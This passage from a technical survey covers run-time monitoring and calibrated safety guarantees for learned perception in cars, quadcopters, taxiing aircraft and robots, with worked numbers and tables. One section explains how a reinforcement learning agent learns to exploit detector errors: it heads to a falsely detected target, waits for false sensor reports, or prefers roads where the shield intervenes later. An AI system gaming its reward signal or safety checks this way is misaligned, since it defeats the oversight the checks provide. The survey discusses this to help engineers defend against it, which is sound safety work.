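In 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every level tested. A version that averaged errors over viewpoints exceeded the limit every time. This guarantee is much more useful than one tied to a particular planner, but it applies only to static obstacles. A pedestrian who steps back when the car speeds up is reacting to the policy, and viewpoints recorded in advance cannot include that reaction.

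### Recalibrating after each update

If other agents react to the system's behaviour, engineers can alternate between driving and calibrating. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) run the current controller, compute new conformal bounds from the recorded runs, move the margins most of the way towards these bounds, and repeat until the margins hardly change. They assume that the process is a contraction, meaning that one round of calibration and driving brings any two different distributions of runs closer together. Under this assumption, the process converges to a fixed point, where the controller produces the same distribution of runs that was used to calibrate it. The safety guarantee applies only at this fixed point.

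In the simulations, vehicles cross paths while predicting each other's movements. Up to 15% of predictions could fall outside the bounds with two vehicles, and up to 10% with three.

| Vehicles and method | Collisions | Predictions outside the bounds | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2, repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
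| 2, repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3, repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3, repeated calibration and retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. Repeated calibration helped in both cases, although the result with three vehicles slightly exceeded the limit. When Binny and Dixit continued that experiment beyond four rounds, the margins started to change again. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable, so the contraction assumption probably fails there.

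Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. They assume that changing the margin by one unit changes the error in any run by at most $\kappa$ units. Let $q_j$ be the conformal bound from runs with margin $r_j$. The next margin is then large enough if

$$r_{j+1} \;\ge\; q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

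If the new bound $q_j$ is smaller than the current margin $r_j$, the smallest solution for the next margin is $r_j - (r_j - q_j)/(1+\kappa)$, so the margin shrinks by less than $r_j - q_j$. If the bound is larger and $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is $r_j + (q_j - r_j)/(1-\kappa)$, so the margin grows by more than $q_j - r_j$.

In the car-following example, $\kappa = 0.1$, $r_0 = 0$ and $q_0 = 2$, so the next margin is $2/0.9 \approx 2.22$ metres. The car then follows at 22.2 metres, where the error bound is also 2.22 metres.

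The first policy must already be safe, which engineers can usually arrange by using a very large margin. Finding $\kappa$ is harder. The formal derivation assumes that the vehicle, the other agents and the planner all respond gradually to small changes. A perception component can break this assumption if a slightly different path brings a hidden pedestrian into view. The derived value of $\kappa$ also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

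In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres while coverage stayed at its 90% target. When recalibration left out the $\kappa$ term, coverage was close to zero in the early rounds. With six quadcopters, the margin started at 8 metres and the first bound was 1.31 metres. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the next margin was $8 - (8 - 1.31)/1.6 \approx 3.82$ metres, and it later settled at about 1 metre. The convergence theorem requires $\kappa < 1/3$, so it doesn't explain this result. No method caused collisions here, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid them.

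The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same update rule to barrier functions. In a maze with 17 obstacles, each round used 200 calibration runs, and the formula selected the third-largest error as the bound, so about 99% of the calibration runs fell within it. But when the controller adopted the first bound as its margin and kept it, only 66.8% of new runs stayed within it, against a target of 90%. Coverage was 87.2% with recalibration alone and 99.8% with the full rule. Losing coverage removed the proof of safety, but all three controllers still avoided every obstacle.

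The calibration data in each round may also be unrepresentative. If the chance of this is 5% per round, as in the maze, the union bound on the chance of it happening in at least one round reaches 100% after 20 rounds. A guarantee for the whole sequence would need a much smaller failure probability in each round, and therefore more runs.

### Limiting how much the policy may change

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ that may perform better. They restrict the new policy so that no action becomes more than $\beta$ times as likely as under $\pi_0$. If the situations stay the same and the loss $\ell$ is never negative, the expected loss grows by at most the same factor, because

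$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, \ell(x,a)\right] \le \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\ell].$$

With $\beta = 3$, a policy that causes a violation in 1% of cases could therefore cause one in at most 3%. The true rate may be much lower, so Prinster and colleagues estimate it by reweighting the data from the safe policy. They start with a cautious $\beta$ and raise it for as long as the estimated rate stays within the user's risk limit. The restricted policy then draws candidate actions at random and rejects some to keep to the chosen $\beta$.

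The method needs no Lipschitz constant like $\kappa$, but it assumes a stationary environment and policies with known action probabilities. Its experiments include biomolecule design, which involves no camera. Applying it to a car would be difficult because each action changes the next image, so the effects of a policy change compound. If a new policy can make each action up to 10% more likely, it can make a sequence of 100 actions about 13,800 times as likely. If both policies are deterministic, the ratio of new to old probability is unbounded as soon as they choose different actions.

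### Learning from a detector's mistakes

A reinforcement learning agent changes its policy many times, and if its reward depends on a detector, detection errors influence how the policy changes. In the coffee task of Parac and colleagues, 106 of the 108 cells contain no coffee machine. Suppose the sensor always reports coffee in one of these empty cells, perhaps because of a brown vase, and never in the other 105. An agent that explores all cells equally gets a false report in 0.9% of its visits to empty cells. If the vase is closer than the real machines, training on the sensor's reports teaches the agent to go straight to the vase. Almost all the sensor's reports of coffee are then false, even though the sensor itself hasn't changed.

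If sensor errors are independent across time steps, the agent can instead wait for a false report. If the sensor gives one in 1% of time steps, an agent that stands still gets one after 100 steps on average. When the nearest machine is 200 steps away, waiting therefore tends to bring the reward sooner than walking. This makes an error rate measured during exploration a poor guide to the error rate under the trained policy. Engineers should measure it again on the states that this policy visits, or base the reward on the ground truth where a simulator or a human supervisor can provide it.

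A safety shield can block dangerous actions while the agent learns. Suppose the shield assumes that the estimated distance to an obstacle is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distance. For a car that brakes at 8 metres per second every second and must stay 5 metres away, it permits a speed $v$ only if

$$\hat d \;\ge\; 5 + \varepsilon + \frac{v^2}{16},$$

plus the distance travelled before the next check. At 20 metres per second with $\varepsilon = 2$, the estimate must be at least 32 metres plus that distance. If the error bound and the braking model hold, this protects the car whatever the agent has learned, because the shield checks every action.

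However, the bound must hold in every state that the agent can reach, and learning can make the agent more likely to visit states where it fails. An agent rewarded for speed benefits wherever the detector overestimates distances, because the shield intervenes later there. If low sun makes obstacles on one road appear 15 metres too far away, the agent can drive faster on that road and may learn to prefer it. A penalty for collisions counteracts this only if enough collisions occur during training. The shield's proof therefore can't rely on a value of $\varepsilon$ taken from an earlier policy's runs. The worst-case calibration of Dixit and colleagues is a better model for choosing $\varepsilon$, since it doesn't depend on which route the agent learns to take.

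## Checking propositions at run time without the ground truth

A perception contract, as Astorga and colleagues define it, relates the estimate to the ground truth, which is unavailable to a car on the road. If the car's lane detector reports an offset of 0.6 metres, checking that estimate against the contract requires the car's true position. A run-time check has to use the estimates, commands and images available on board.

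### From the estimate back to the truth

One solution is to use an inverse perception contract, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023. While a perception contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true value, an inverse contract maps each estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller can then choose an action that is safe for every value in that set.

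Their test system was a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. Standard marker-recognition software estimated the pad's position, so the only neural network was the inverse contract. The network used the quadcopter's state and the estimate to compute the centre $c$ and the shape matrix $C$ of an ellipsoid, the set of all positions $y$ with $\lVert C(y-c)\rVert \le 1$. Training penalised true positions outside the ellipsoid. It also penalised large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could return one that covers the whole room.

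Sun and colleagues trained it on 5,000 measurements. In new flights, the pad lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. The position errors came mainly from a lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues increased this lag by enlarging the camera's buffer from one image to five, the error rate rose to 11.05%. The ellipsoids fit the training conditions tightly, and their size does not show whether those conditions have changed.

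The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. If the ellipsoid fitted in a box of that size, the quadcopter landed at its centre. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that acted on every estimate without this check failed in 9 of 10. Sun and colleagues point out that a new measurement need not be more accurate than the last, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring forever.

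They also prove that, with high probability over the training data, the error rate is at most

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{12L}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} + \epsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $p$ the number of network parameters, $L$ a Lipschitz constant, and $\alpha$ a constant of the training loss. The published layer sizes imply about 10,900 parameters. With 5,000 examples, the middle term alone exceeds 1 unless $L/\alpha$ is below about 0.06, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing here and the evidence is the flight tests.

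Those tests give the error rate over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid. Suppose 0.2% of all ellipsoids miss the pad and 2% are small enough for a landing. If all the misses are among the small ellipsoids, one landing in ten fails. Engineers should therefore measure the error rate separately for the estimates that the system acts on.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

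Miao and colleagues use a similar set to correct estimates in adaptive cruise control. (The paper is dated 2026, but a version was online by September 2024, and its detectors are from that period or older.) If $M(x)$ is the set of estimates that perception may return in state $x$, the preimage of an estimate $z$ is

$$M^{-1}(z) = \{\, x : z \in M(x) \,\}.$$

If perception errs by at most 2 metres, an estimate of 32 metres means the true value is between 30 and 34 metres, a range called the estimate's preimage. The corrected system passes the riskiest value in this range, 30 metres, to the controller.

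The safety theorem requires conformance, meaning that the true state always lies in the preimage. It also requires a risk function with the strong property that any action that keeps a riskier state in the invariant also keeps a less risky one there. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 30 metres also stops in time for one at 34. The property is harder to satisfy for steering. Cars at the left and right edges of a lane are equally far from the centre, but the car at the left edge has to steer right, and the same command takes the car at the right edge off the road.

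The theorem doesn't use correctness, the other half of the contract definition. If $M$ were also correct, every estimate it allows would already be safe, and the method would have nothing to fix. The method is therefore useful when $M$ describes the network's errors accurately and some of those errors are dangerous.

Miao and colleagues learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, using a Bayesian neural network, which returns a range of possible answers instead of one. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on three tracks in six kinds of weather, with three steering controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the real detectors.

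| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 of 18 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 of 18 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 18 | 15 |

The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe combinations safe, and these runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In each of the 12 remaining cases, the true state was outside the preimage at some point. On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Conformance can't fully explain these failures, though, because the kinematic controller was safe with the same learned preimage in the same weather. That controller may have tolerated the violations better, or steered the car into fewer states where they occur.

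### Sequences of estimates that keep the system safe

A monitor can also work without a description of the network's errors. In their work on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues allow perception to return any output and compute which output sequences keep the system safe. They model the controller and the dynamics as a finite transition system, mark the error states, and work backwards to find every estimate that makes reaching an error state unavoidable. The sequences without such estimates form the weakest assumption, meaning that a perception component keeps the system safe if and only if all its output sequences satisfy it.

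The full version of the assumption refers to both true states and estimates. For run-time use, Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a stricter version that refers only to estimates. Their example is the taxiing aircraft with TaxiNet, here with three strips (left, centre and right) and three headings. The controller reacts to the nine possible estimates as follows.

- It turns right after "left, straight", "left, pointing left" and "centre, pointing left".
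- It turns left after "right, straight", "right, pointing right" and "centre, pointing right".
- It goes straight after the other three.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the first estimate is wrong:

| Step | True state | Estimate | Command | Commands that would cause an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre, straight | Left, straight | Right | None |
| 2 | Right, pointing right | Right, pointing right | Left | Right, straight on |
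| 3 | Right, straight | Right, straight | Left | Right |
| 4 | Centre, pointing left | Centre, pointing left | Right | Left |

After step 4 the aircraft is back in the centre and pointing straight ahead. The false estimate in step 1 does no immediate harm, so the assumption allows it. But in step 2 the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it goes straight and turns too far if it turns right again, so only the three estimates that lead to a left turn are safe. One of them, "centre, pointing right", is wrong about the position but still allowed.

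The monitor can follow this sequence without seeing the true state because the model is deterministic. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine how the aircraft moves from its known starting point. The monitor's size confirms this. It has 7 states for three strips and 301 for 101 strips, exactly the number of combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach. The monitor is in effect navigating by dead reckoning, so a gust that pushes the real aircraft sideways would invalidate the monitor's verdicts until someone resets it. If the model included gusts, the monitor would have to track several possible positions at once, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sometimes no assumption about the estimates alone can guarantee safety.

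They confirmed with the PRISM model checker that the monitored system never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But the system aborts the run whenever an estimate violates the assumption, and the probability of an abort tends to 1 as runs get longer. With the error rates in the published code, the probability of an abort in the first two steps is about 8%. In this model, the monitor aborts in exactly those steps where the unmonitored aircraft would have made an error, so it replaces each accident with an abort.

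The full version is useful before deployment because it lists the acceptable estimates for each true state, and engineers can check the network's estimates against that list on individual labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses these lists to work out requirements for the network.

### Guards inside the network

A network's internal activity can sometimes indicate that its estimate is likely to be wrong. In their probabilistic analysis of the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules describing neuron activity in TaxiNet's last layers that tends to accompany an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If the activity for an image matches a rule, the system discards the estimate and reads the camera again. After a set number of failures in a row, it aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest it could also slow down or notify an operator.

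Of 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. Position accuracy rose from 62.39% on all images to 65.78% on those that passed, and heading accuracy rose from 69.99% to 76%. The counts imply that the heading was right on only 42% of the rejected images, so the rules do separate good images from bad ones, but the heading was wrong on almost a quarter of the images that passed.

These modest gains multiply over several steps. The sequence of three wrong moves that most often takes the aircraft off the taxiway has a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.009 when calculated with the error rates for images that pass.

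The probability of aborting looks very small because the model treats repeated camera readings as independent. With a failure rate of 17.9%, three failures in a row would have a probability of 0.006. But if low sun causes the failure, the next image will probably fail too.

### Temporal formulas over detections and embeddings

Some temporal logics avoid the need for ground truth because their formulas describe only the detector's output. A formula can require, for example, that a pedestrian reported with high confidence in one frame appear again nearby in the next. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a software library that monitors such formulas while the system runs, and tests it in the CARLA simulator. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds a spatial logic, but monitoring it can take a lot of computation. Such formulas catch detections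 that flicker, but a detector that never reports a certain pedestrian still satisfies the example formula.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines propositions without a detector. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and similar scenes tend to get nearby vectors. An engineer supplies reference images for each proposition, for example images of an empty gripper for "not grasped". The proposition is true if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. In the paper's example, $\epsilon = 0.409$ and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. "Always not grasped" therefore fails at the fourth frame, where the robot does grasp the object.

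They choose the threshold in one of two ways, both of which need labelled runs. One maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The other, a conformal method, takes the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the proposition is really true, then ranks these values across runs to set the threshold. In a new run, the monitor then recognises the proposition in every frame where it is true, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

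This guarantee covers only recall, so a threshold large enough that the proposition is always reported as true would also satisfy it. Whether recall is enough depends on the formula. For "always not near the obstacle", the dangerous mistake is to miss that the robot is near, which the conformal threshold limits. For "eventually at the goal", the dangerous mistake is to report that the robot is at the goal when it is somewhere else, and the guarantee does not limit such reports.

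In the first experiment, a simulated car drove among goals and an obstacle, with $\alpha = 0.10$.

| Proposition | Precision, F1 threshold | Recall, F1 threshold | Precision, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The conformal threshold improved recall for the goal but slightly reduced it for the obstacle, where recall matters most for safety. For the goal, the monitor agreed with the ground truth in 98.6% of frames. The other scores imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have agreed in about 95%.

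On three simulated manipulation tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.817 with the F1 threshold and 0.789 with the conformal one. The better of two other embedding-based monitors scored 0.790. Scores varied much more across tasks, from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object.

Kapoor and colleagues also used recordings of real robots. In five episodes, the average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Because Qwen2-VL-2B is a small vision-language model from 2024, the comparison provides little evidence about current models. In a separate test on 15 episodes, the monitor identified the order "hold, then release" correctly every time, but its precision for "release" was only 0.162. With a recall of 1 and an agreement of 0.163, it must have reported "release" in nearly every frame. It would then have found a release after every hold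 whatever the robot did, so the perfect score for order is no evidence that the monitor works.

This happens because an open gripper looks much the same before it picks something up as after it lets go. "Release" depends on the past, which a single image doesn't show. It would be better to use "open" as the proposition and specify in the temporal formula that the gripper held something earlier.

### Monitors for specifications that change

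Hoxha and colleagues, in a paper also from May 2026, estimate physical quantities such as the clearance in front of a robot. Their monitor subtracts a conformal margin from each estimate, then reports "safe" if the formula still holds and "uncertain" otherwise. An operator can change the formula without retraining the network.

Hoxha and colleagues compare two designs. The rolling monitor estimates and stores seven quantities at each time step, so it can evaluate any formula about them over the last 17 steps. The semantic-basis monitor directly predicts 70 values, the minimum and maximum of each quantity over each of five time windows. It can evaluate any formula that combines these values with "and" and "or". They prove that no smaller set of values suffices for all these formulas, provided that the rule for combining the values is monotone and does not amplify errors. However, an operator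 who needs a new time window has to retrain the network.

For short windows, the rolling monitor can be more precise because its network has an easier task. In the simulated pedestrian crossing, its margin for front clearance was 0.21 over 2 steps, compared with 0.33 for the semantic-basis monitor. Over 17 steps, the rolling monitor's margin was larger, at 2.25 compared with 0.56, because it has to allow for the worst error at any of the stored steps.

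The second test used 567 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The monitor received simple bird's-eye images drawn from the recorded positions, so the test omitted glare, dirt and most other problems of a real camera. For front clearance over 17 steps, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85.5% of time steps as safe and the rolling monitor 74.4%.

### What "satisfied" means for a learned proposition

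The 90% guarantee held for every formula in the Waymo test, but it covers safe and unsafe moments together. One safety requirement held in 96% of time steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, including 31.9% of those that violated the requirement, so an operator relying on it to catch violations would miss almost a third of them. These false certificates make up only about 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%.

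With the stricter bounds that hold throughout a run, the monitor issued no false certificates in the test, but the share of steps it certified for the same requirement fell from 85% to 52%. A combination of three safety requirements held in 34% of steps, and the monitor certified none of those steps.

For an embedding-based monitor, "satisfied" means that the images were close enough to the reference images at the right times. The temporal logic adds no error, but the evidence that closeness reflects the true state of the world comes from the labelled runs. Kapoor and colleagues define a monitor as semantically correct if its verdict matches that of a monitor with access to the true states on every run. Their experiments measure how often the two monitors agree, which is useful evidence only for scenes like those tested.

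Sometimes an engineer can avoid the learned proposition. For the real robots, Kapoor and colleagues took the true values of "hold" and "release" from the position of the gripper, which the robot measures anyway. A monitor that used this sensor directly would have had no visual ambiguity to resolve and would have been less likely to fail at the same time as the camera-based controller.

### Alarms without a safe fallback

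An alarm prevents an accident only if a safe action is still possible when it arrives. The quadcopter can hover and measure again, and the taxiing aircraft can usually stop. The car that must stop 5 metres before an obstacle needs the alarm at least 30 metres from the obstacle when driving at 20 metres per second. If the monitor takes half a second to produce a result, the check must start at least 40 metres away.

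The fallback also shouldn't depend on the estimate that caused the alarm. A car can brake in a straight line for a short time without a camera, but changing lanes requires an estimate of where the lanes are.

When an estimate violates a generated assumption, the system could ignore the estimate and execute a safe command instead of aborting. This is possible because the assumption keeps the model aircraft out of any state without a safe command. In step 2 of the example, the system would turn left. But it would then be steering by dead reckoning, and each further step without a reliable estimate would add to the error in its position.

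If a state has no safe action, better monitoring cannot create one, so the controller has to keep the system out of that state. The car can do this by slowing down before the monitor confirms that anything is wrong. At 10 metres per second it can stop in 6.25 metres, so an alarm 12 metres from the obstacle is early enough. Slowing down is also a more practical response to an "uncertain" verdict than an emergency stop, since a monitor that certifies 52% of time steps would otherwise stop the car almost half the time.
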